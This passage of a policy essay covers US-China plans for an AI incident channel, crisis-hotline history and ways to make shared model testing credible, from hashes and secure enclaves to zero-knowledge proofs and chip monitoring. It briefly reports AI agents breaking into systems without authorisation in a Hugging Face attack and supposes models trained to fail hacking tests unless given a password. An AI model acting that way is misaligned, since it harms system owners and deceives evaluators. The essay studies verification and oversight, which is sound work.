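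The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government kept the usual term. The two announcements are otherwise almost identical, so the two sides had at least negotiated a common text. But they had only agreed to establish a channel, which does not guarantee a working one.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss keeping humans in command. He also wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

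An exchange of testing practices would share the Network's least sensitive work with a rival for the first time. It would be only a weak signal of either side's intentions, but it could help with incidents if the two sides learned to read each other's logs and used the same terms for the same failures. EconoTimes notes that China's public summary did not list testing among the topics, so the exchange was an American expectation rather than a published agreement.

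### The Shenzhen meeting and the November dialogue

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention the incident channel.

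The next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not say what these would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Bessent was more specific on television that day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he said the leaders had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This would go further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA found that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. A Chinese general would have only an American official's description of it, and neither military could easily check whether the other was complying.

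The leaders' meeting was separate from the dialogue their governments had promised for November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, dates the dialogue to 27 November and describes preparations for the agenda and the list of participants. No other news report cited here gives that date, and the reports on the summit do not describe a session of the dialogue in Shenzhen. The dialogue is therefore better described as scheduled than as completed.

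On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. After that accusation, a Chinese official could reasonably doubt that the US government would believe a Chinese notice about an accident.

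### What the governments have not published

Neither government's September statement defines "incident". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In November the investor Stephen Wu was still asking whether the term would cover a stolen model or a market crash, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

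Analysts disagree about where the threshold will probably be. Triolo thinks a warning would probably be triggered if an agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If the Medicare portal had been Chinese, Triolo's threshold would have required a warning, but Chan's probably wouldn't have.

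A low reporting threshold could produce so many messages that officials stopped reading them carefully. A high one would leave the channel unused for years and exclude minor break-ins that a nervous government might still see as preparation for an attack. The two countries could use both thresholds, with technical staff exchanging routine notices about any unauthorised access and political leaders hearing only about serious cases. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, argues that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

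Neither side has announced who would staff the channel. Triolo suggests technical experts, perhaps in the existing AI institutes. So far, economic officials have led the work. Bessent runs the Treasury and He Lifeng leads China's trade negotiations. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* that when a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry in October when the dialogue would first meet, the spokesperson referred the question to the responsible department. Economic officials may have the leaders' confidence, but they don't normally defend networks or command missiles, so they would have to pass a warning on to people who do.

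The governments have published no deadlines either. Bessent promised a way to notify the other side swiftly, but gave no number of hours. It also matters when a deadline starts to run. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI couldn't have met a 24-hour deadline counted from the attack. If the 24 hours had started when OpenAI identified its agents, it could have met the deadline as late as 21 July, eight days after the attack ended. A better rule might require a first message as soon as a company had reason to suspect its own agents.

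The September statements also give companies no duties. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told The Straits Times that private-sector involvement was a key missing element. The governments haven't explained what a state should do after it receives a warning. They could, for example, require it to acknowledge the message within an hour or to hold off retaliating while both sides examine the logs.

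### What analysts expect

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, thinks a notification system could work without "strategic mutual trust", because both sides need only recognise that they share vulnerabilities. He wants named contacts, a common classification of incidents and emergency procedures. This conflicts with George Chen's view that substance will come only after the two countries have built trust.

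Sun seems right about accidents. Even a state that would exploit its rival's restraint usually doesn't want a war that one of its companies started by mistake, so it has a selfish reason to send honest warnings. But because self-interest can explain those warnings, they are weak evidence that the state has become more trustworthy. A warning channel could therefore prevent a war while leaving mistrust almost unchanged.

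Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that current relations between the two countries allow. He still sees some value in the dialogue as a confidence-building measure. Harjani expects the channel to do little to slow competition between companies, and doubts whether governments will use it well.

Others hope the channel will be a first step. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that the two countries begin with narrow technical problems and discuss red lines only after they have gradually restored some trust. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University has a more modest near-term aim, that each side explain how it sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Governments could measure progress towards that aim without measuring trust, for example by counting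 the incidents they discussed and how often their accounts agreed.

### How earlier warnings succeeded and failed

A warning works only if a company notices the incident and tells its government, the government decides to warn its rival, someone on the other side answers, and the message reaches the officials who would order a response. If each of these five steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the warning works only 59% of the time. Earlier warnings failed at several of these steps.

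After the Chernobyl nuclear reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for more than two days. It announced the accident only after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. That September, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to promptly notify others of the time, place and nature of any nuclear accident that could spread significant radiation across its borders. States can choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, where military secrecy is greatest.

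A legal duty doesn't guarantee a warning. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied any accident at its nuclear plants. The radiation still gave other states evidence that something had happened. An AI agent may leave traces only on the computers it enters, so other states would have fewer ways to challenge a denial.

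On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the warning didn't reach the radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile fired from a submarine. President Yeltsin activated the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike before the Russians concluded that the rocket was no threat. After an AI accident, a state would have less time to get a warning to the right people, because nobody can announce an accident weeks in advance.

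The United States and China have had particular trouble with unanswered calls. The Straits Times notes that in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, and American diplomats spent hours trying to get Chinese officials to answer their calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart.

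These refusals were probably political, since the telephones worked. One common explanation is that Chinese officials won't speak in a crisis until their leaders have settled on a position. Another is that Beijing fears a reliable hotline would encourage American forces to take more risks near China. Both problems would remain if the subject were AI. An American official who received no reply might also mistake the silence for a sign of guilt while the Chinese side was still deciding what to say.

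The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 has a better record. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other so closely that they sometimes collided. The two navies agreed to keep a safe distance, to use common signals and not to simulate attacks on each other's ships. They also agreed to give notice of activities that endangered ships or aircraft, normally three to five days ahead. Officers met every year to review incidents, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Dangerous encounters became less common, though they didn't stop.

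The agreement worked partly because both crews had usually seen what happened, so a false account was easy to challenge. It also dealt with a narrow problem that both navies wanted to solve. Accounts of AI incidents are harder to check because the victim may see only the end of a long chain of actions, and the rest of the evidence may be on a foreign company's servers.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a similar routine for AI, modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. They argue that the two countries can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something. But China suspended the maritime talks in August 2022, after the US House Speaker visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. Regular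 meetings can give officials practice in handling incidents, but either leader can still cancel them when relations worsen.

Governments can at least find out in advance whether the equipment works. The hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 carried written messages, and operators at both ends tested it every hour by sending passages from books. The United States and China could test a channel for AI incidents the same way and add surprise drills, in which one side reports an invented incident and times how long the other takes to get the message to its military commanders.

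## What would make a shared evaluation credible

Drills can show whether a warning reaches the right officials, but not whether it is true. Joint tests of AI models raise the same doubt about their results. Suppose state B tells state A that tests show B's newest model can't break into the computers that control power stations. That result could mislead A in at least seven ways, and a credible test would have to deal with each.

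### How a result can mislead

B may have tested one model and given its army another, or retrained the model after the test, so A needs evidence that the tested model is the one in use. Ideally, it also covers the tools around the model. Singapore's institute has published advice on testing complete systems in realistic settings, according to AISI, but such tests are harder to get right. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that moving from single models to systems of several agents adds many more sources of variation to the result.

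B's testers may not have tried hard enough. If a model succeeds in 2% of its break-in attempts, testers who allow ten attempts have an 18% chance of seeing it succeed, while testers who allow a hundred have an 87% chance. A patient attacker's effort would be closer to a hundred attempts than to ten. Testers also need enough access to switch off the model's safeguards, because B's army could do that. They need to be able to train the model briefly on similar tasks too, which can bring out an ability that its developer has hidden.

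The choice of tasks can decide the result. B could pick tasks that its model happens to fail, and A could pick tasks on which almost any model looks dangerous. Both sides therefore have to agree on the type of task, the scoring and the pass mark before anyone sees a result.

Honest testers also make mistakes, as the Network's testers did when they swapped the names of two models. A second team can catch such errors if B keeps an exact copy of the tested model. The second team should use its own software, because two teams using the same faulty program would get the same wrong score.

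An evaluator may depend on the party it is testing, which can make its favourable reports less credible. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is safe, and that an independent evaluator would call 95% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones safe. A favourable report from that evaluator should raise A's belief to about 90%. If an evaluator that feared losing its contract would call 95% of safe models and 60% of dangerous ones safe, the same report should raise A's belief only to about 61%.

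Even a sound result goes out of date within months, and a developer can change a model in days. Each result should therefore have an expiry date, and B should agree in advance to a new test.

Finally, B may lie. Suppose B would gain 10 units from a false report if nobody found out and lose 40 if somebody did. B can then expect to gain from lying if the chance of discovery is below 20%. Better tests can raise that chance, but A also has to make sure that B would lose the 40 units if discovered, for example by threatening to end an agreement that B values.

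### A test that neither side controls

Rivals could meet most of these conditions with a test that neither can run or alter alone. Suppose governments A and B want to find out whether B's model can take over a power station's control system. They would first write down the question, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts. AISI reports that France's institute advises evaluators to start by working out which decision a result will inform. A and B might agree to delay the model's release if it solves more than 20 of 200 tasks.

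B then commits itself to a model by giving A the model's *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same string, changing even one number in the file produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A can therefore use the hash to recognise the model later but can't reconstruct the weights from it.

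States A and B could each write 100 tasks, encrypt them and give the other state a hash of them. B can't train its model on A's tasks because it can't read them, and neither state can replace its tasks later without changing the hash. To check that the tasks are fair, the states could run them on an older model that anyone can download. If that model solves most of A's tasks, they are too easy to reveal a new danger.

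The test also needs a computer that both sides trust. They could buy ten identical servers, pick one at random for the test, and take the other nine apart. If B had secretly altered one server, there would be only a 10% chance of using it in the test. Otherwise, it would be among the nine taken apart, and A might find the alteration. The Open Skies Treaty had a similar rule. As Bucknall and colleagues note, the observed country could inspect the foreign aircraft before its flight to check that it carried only the agreed sensors, or could supply its own aircraft.

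On the day of the test, the server loads the model and checks its hash. It then decrypts the tasks inside its protected memory, runs them and counts the successes. The server releases only a signed "yes" or "no" on whether the model solved more than 20 tasks. Both sides then watch technicians destroy the server's storage.

A single overall answer protects both sides' secrets. If the server reported each task separately, B would learn which of A's hacking problems its model could solve, and A would learn where B's model was strong. The two sides also have to limit the number of questions, because with eight well-chosen yes-or-no questions about the total, A could work out exactly how many of the 200 tasks B's model had solved.

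This design doesn't deal with a model that B has trained to fail at hacking unless given a secret password. A's testers could look for this by training the model further inside the server, but that would take much more computing power and might still miss it. The two sides would also have to agree on how long A could look.

### Secure hardware

The design relies on a feature of some processors called a *trusted execution environment*, a closed-off area whose memory is encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The processor can also sign a list of hashes of the software it has loaded, using a key that the manufacturer built in and that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. Someone far away can check the signature and know which program ran.

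*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype close to the design above. The model's owner and the auditor each send encrypted files to the closed-off area, which runs the test and releases a single combined result. A signed record links that result to the hashes of the model and the test. The prototype can also give later users signed proof that they are using the model that passed. This could show A which model was running a public service in B, but it wouldn't work for B's secret military models, because A cannot query them.

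The researchers used Amazon's version of the technology and ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on three public benchmarks with 500 prompts each:

| | Closed-off area | Same type of processor, no protection | AI chip, no protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost of 100,000 tokens** | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| **Tokens per second** | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| **Score on a general knowledge test** | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

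Protection roughly doubled the running time, and most of the remaining slowdown came from using an ordinary processor instead of an AI chip. At 1.84 tokens a second, a model that wrote the 2.5 million tokens allowed in the Network's hacking test would need about 16 days for one attempt, compared with three and a half hours on the unprotected AI chip. Schnabl and colleagues think that AI chips with built-in protection could reduce the slowdown to about five times.

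Fitting the model into the protected memory required compressing it, which probably explains much of the drop in its score. If B's model also had to be compressed, A would be testing a slightly weaker model than the one B uses.

The hardest problem for rival states is that they must all trust the hardware manufacturer, in this case Amazon, an American company. The Chinese government would have good reason to doubt that Amazon could refuse an order from Washington to read the protected memory. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several manufacturers. A state could then believe the result if it trusted at least one of them, but the model would be less secure because a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could leak it.

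### Proof without disclosure

Nuclear experts have worked on a similar problem. A treaty that limits warheads might need inspectors to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but its owner won't let them see how it works. In 2014, the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a solution.

Inspectors want to know whether an object matches a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps because the inspectors picked it at random from a deployed missile. They could fire neutrons through both and count how many come out at each point, but the counts would reveal the design. So the owner secretly loads each detector with a starting count that would bring the total to 1,000 for a genuine warhead. If a genuine warhead lets 700 neutrons through at some point, the owner loads 300 there. If the second object is genuine, the inspectors see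 1,000 everywhere and learn only that the two objects match. If it is a fake that lets 800 through at that point, they see 1,100 there.

The owner could still cheat by loading one set of detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the inspectors choose at random which set goes behind which object. Half the time they will put the rigged set behind the genuine warhead, and the totals will be wrong. After five repetitions, a cheat has a 3% chance of escaping notice. A team at Princeton tested a version of the method in 2016, using metal cubes instead of warheads.

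This is a *zero-knowledge proof*, a procedure that convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The version for AI models uses equations instead of neutrons. B's computer turns each step of the model's calculation into equations and proves that they are consistent. A checks them at random points without seeing the weights. If B had used a different model from the one it committed to, the check would almost certainly fail. A doesn't have to trust the manufacturer of B's chips, which is a large advantage over secure hardware.

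The proofs are still slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the existing zkLLM system took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with seven billion parameters, and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. If a test needed 1,000 such proofs, producing them one after another would take four and a half days. Testing agents would take even longer because they run the model many times on long records. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) gives a mean proving time of 526 seconds for the largest of three versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, on a text of 16 tokens and without a special AI chip.

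The first of these papers also proposes a much faster method, which takes milliseconds and produces a proof of about 3.4 megabytes. It is faster partly because the proof covers only one path through the model. But the proof has to include the weights on that path, so every check reveals a small part of the model. This might be acceptable when a company's paying customers run the checks, but probably not when a rival government could ask for thousands of them.

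Researchers are also developing ways to prove how a developer trained a model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long this would take for models with up to 13 billion parameters. The estimates add up separate timings of each type of operation on artificial data, so they don't show that a complete proof would work at that scale. A working version would let B prove that it had trained a model on a particular set of data, but not where the data came from, which is what Washington and Beijing disagree about in the copying dispute.

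Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs both show that a particular model produced a particular score, but they cannot show that the test was hard enough or that the state being evaluated is not using a different model elsewhere.

### Models that nobody declares

A state can pass a genuine test with one model while keeping a better one secret. For this reason, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two jobs. Inspectors must check that the computing a state declared was what it claimed, and that the state did no large-scale computing it hadn't declared.

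The second job may be possible because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Suppose inspectors know that a data centre has 20,000 chips, which can supply 1.8 million chip-days of work over 90 days. If B can account for only 1.5 million, it has to explain the other 300,000, which is equivalent to about 3,300 chips running the whole time.

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence about how a state uses its chips. Chips could log their activity, while separate devices could record the data passing between chips or measure their electricity use. The other three sources are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and spying. Baker and colleagues think each could provide meaningful evidence by itself. However, a determined state could probably get around the technical measures until researchers make substantial progress. Nobody has yet built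 or stress-tested many of these technologies. States could start using the human sources sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that can threaten its engineers.

Some simpler steps could be taken sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that inspectors could start counting the chips in known data centres within a year, and could be monitoring everything that goes in and out within two years. That monitoring would resemble the permanent monitoring of missile factories under the START treaty.

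Finding unknown data centres is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how the chance of detection changes with size, which they measure in H100s, a common type of Nvidia AI chip:

| Size of site | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | Uses about 10 megawatts and has large cooling plants that satellites can usually spot |
| 1,000 chips | Can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket |
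| 100 chips | Fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside |

These sizes are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. The paper cannot rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although the larger site would be difficult to conceal. It cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch found the buildings for only 15% of the chips, partly because it looked only for large sites, and intelligence agencies can presumably find more.

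A hidden site with 10,000 chips could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, in about 12 days if each chip ran at 40% of its top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. This uses the estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ operations for R1 in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Better training methods will reduce the number of chips needed. A state that has stolen another country's model needs even fewer, because running a model takes much less computing than training it.

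Scher and colleagues propose an agreement strict enough to deal with small sites. The United States and China would ban any group of more than 16 H100s outside monitored buildings, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Each country would also do its own verification. Scher and colleagues want to prevent the development of superintelligence, a much larger aim than making test results credible, and they accept that the political will doesn't exist. Inspectors with daily access to a rival's chips would also be close to its most valuable secrets, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

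Imperfect monitoring could still make a shared test more useful. Suppose A thinks there is a 30% chance that B has a secret model, and that monitoring would find such a model 60% of the time. If the monitors find nothing, A should lower its estimate to about 15%, whereas the shared test alone would have left it at 30%.

### Who could run the test

The choice of evaluator affects both how much access testers get and whether a rival believes them:

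| Evaluator | Main strength | Main weakness for a rival |
|---|---|---|
| **National institute** | Has staff with security clearance and contacts at the companies | Works for the government whose claims are in doubt |
| **Paired teams from both states** | Each government hears the result from its own experts | Each team learns how the other tests |
| **Neutral state** | Has less to gain from either result | May lack skilled testers and depend on one side for chips |
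| **International body** | Can build up permanent staff and rules for handling secrets | Takes years to create, and members may use it to spy |

A national institute is the easiest choice because it already exists, but its access to models can be limited even at home. In an order signed in June 2026, President Trump asked companies to give the government access to advanced models a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A Chinese official would wonder how much American testers could find in a month, and whether they would report anything embarrassing.

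Paired teams seem the best choice for a first test between the United States and China because neither side would have to trust a third party. American and Soviet scientists worked this way when they measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988. The teams could begin with models that anyone can download, as the Network did, so that early mistakes would expose few secrets. They would first need a common method, and the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects could help provide one.

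A neutral state could provide the building and pick the server at random even without expert testers of its own. Singapore has more experience than most states, having led parts of all three joint exercises, but it belongs to the Network, which China has not joined.

An international body would make the most sense if the tests became routine. The UN panel couldn't do this work under its present mandate, which limits it to reviewing existing research on non-military AI. A new body would have to keep intelligence agencies from using it for their own purposes, as the CIA did with inspection teams in Iraq.

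### Keeping secrets and keeping trust

An international body that can keep secrets could also collect evidence that states won't publish, as Carnegie and Carson argue. At a closed session in February 1993, for example, the United States showed the International Atomic Energy Agency's governing board satellite photographs of North Korean nuclear sites. The agency had already found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations, and the photographs strengthened its case for inspecting two sites.

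The same arrangement could help with undeclared models. If A's spies discovered a hidden data centre in B, A could give the location to the organisation, which would request a visit without explaining how it knew. This would make a false declaration riskier for B. But A would choose which secrets to pass on, and would be unlikely to report its own hidden data centres. The organisation would therefore learn most about the enemies of the countries with the best spies, and B might come to see it as serving those countries.

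Secrecy also weakens public trust. In September 2026, a coalition of American advocacy groups asked President Trump to publish the rules under which the government reviews new AI models. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), also argues that the government should develop the framework transparently. The objection would be stronger if a foreign government took part, because officials would be sharing secrets with a rival on terms the public could not read.

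Governments can publish the rules of a test, the hash of the model and the final result, and keep only the tasks and intelligence secret. Outsiders could then check that nobody had changed the rules after seeing the result, but they would still have to take the secret part on trust. If something went wrong, a leader who wanted to continue the exchange would find that trust hard to defend at home.

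### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These *embedded evaluators* could see much more than a government institute that tests a finished model for a few weeks. They might watch training, read internal records and question engineers.

OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls them good choices with limited powers. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models work against their developers. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will examine what happens inside the models, mainly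 to help OpenAI's researchers.

These assessments focus on whether models behave as OpenAI intends and whether its safeguards work. A foreign government would learn little from them about how well the models can hack or design weapons, and nothing about models that the American armed forces have adapted for their own use.

The evaluators also don't fully control what they publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the cuts affect its conclusions. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired objected that these terms make it easy for the company to hide things.

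Anthropic's plans raise different doubts. Its first embedded evaluator is Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic has also given METR employee-level access, but for only six researchers. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks six people can't audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

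According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication in early October. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information. Companies have good reason to worry about leaks, but a Chinese official couldn't tell whether a missing paragraph had described a trade secret or a dangerous ability.

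*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance that can be used to judge how far these arrangements fall short. The lowest is an audit lasting a few weeks, in which auditors use the same interface as customers and receive some additional private information. The second takes months and includes internal documents and interviews. At the highest, auditors check continuously for deliberate deception and understand the company's systems, hardware and management well enough to give what the paper calls "treaty-grade" confirmation. The OpenAI agreements appear to be closest to the second level. A rival government would want the highest, because it can't rule out that the company and the American government are deceiving it together.

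The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed on 29 September 2026, makes outside scrutiny more common without solving this problem. The companies agreed to use internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Beijing could therefore receive reports from six auditors who had measured different things.

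Neither arrangement would likely convince a hostile government that a company's models were harmless, but both could be more useful after an accident. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack included findings that embarrassed OpenAI, which gives outsiders some reason to believe its account of what the agents were trying to do. If another company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital, evaluators already inside the company could examine the records much sooner than METR did. But they would need the company's permission to tell a foreign government what they had found.

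China would have more reason to believe these evaluators if it had helped to choose them. China and the United States could draw up a list of candidate organisations and each strike out names, as parties to a commercial dispute sometimes do when choosing an arbitrator. Washington would presumably demand the same access to DeepSeek in return.
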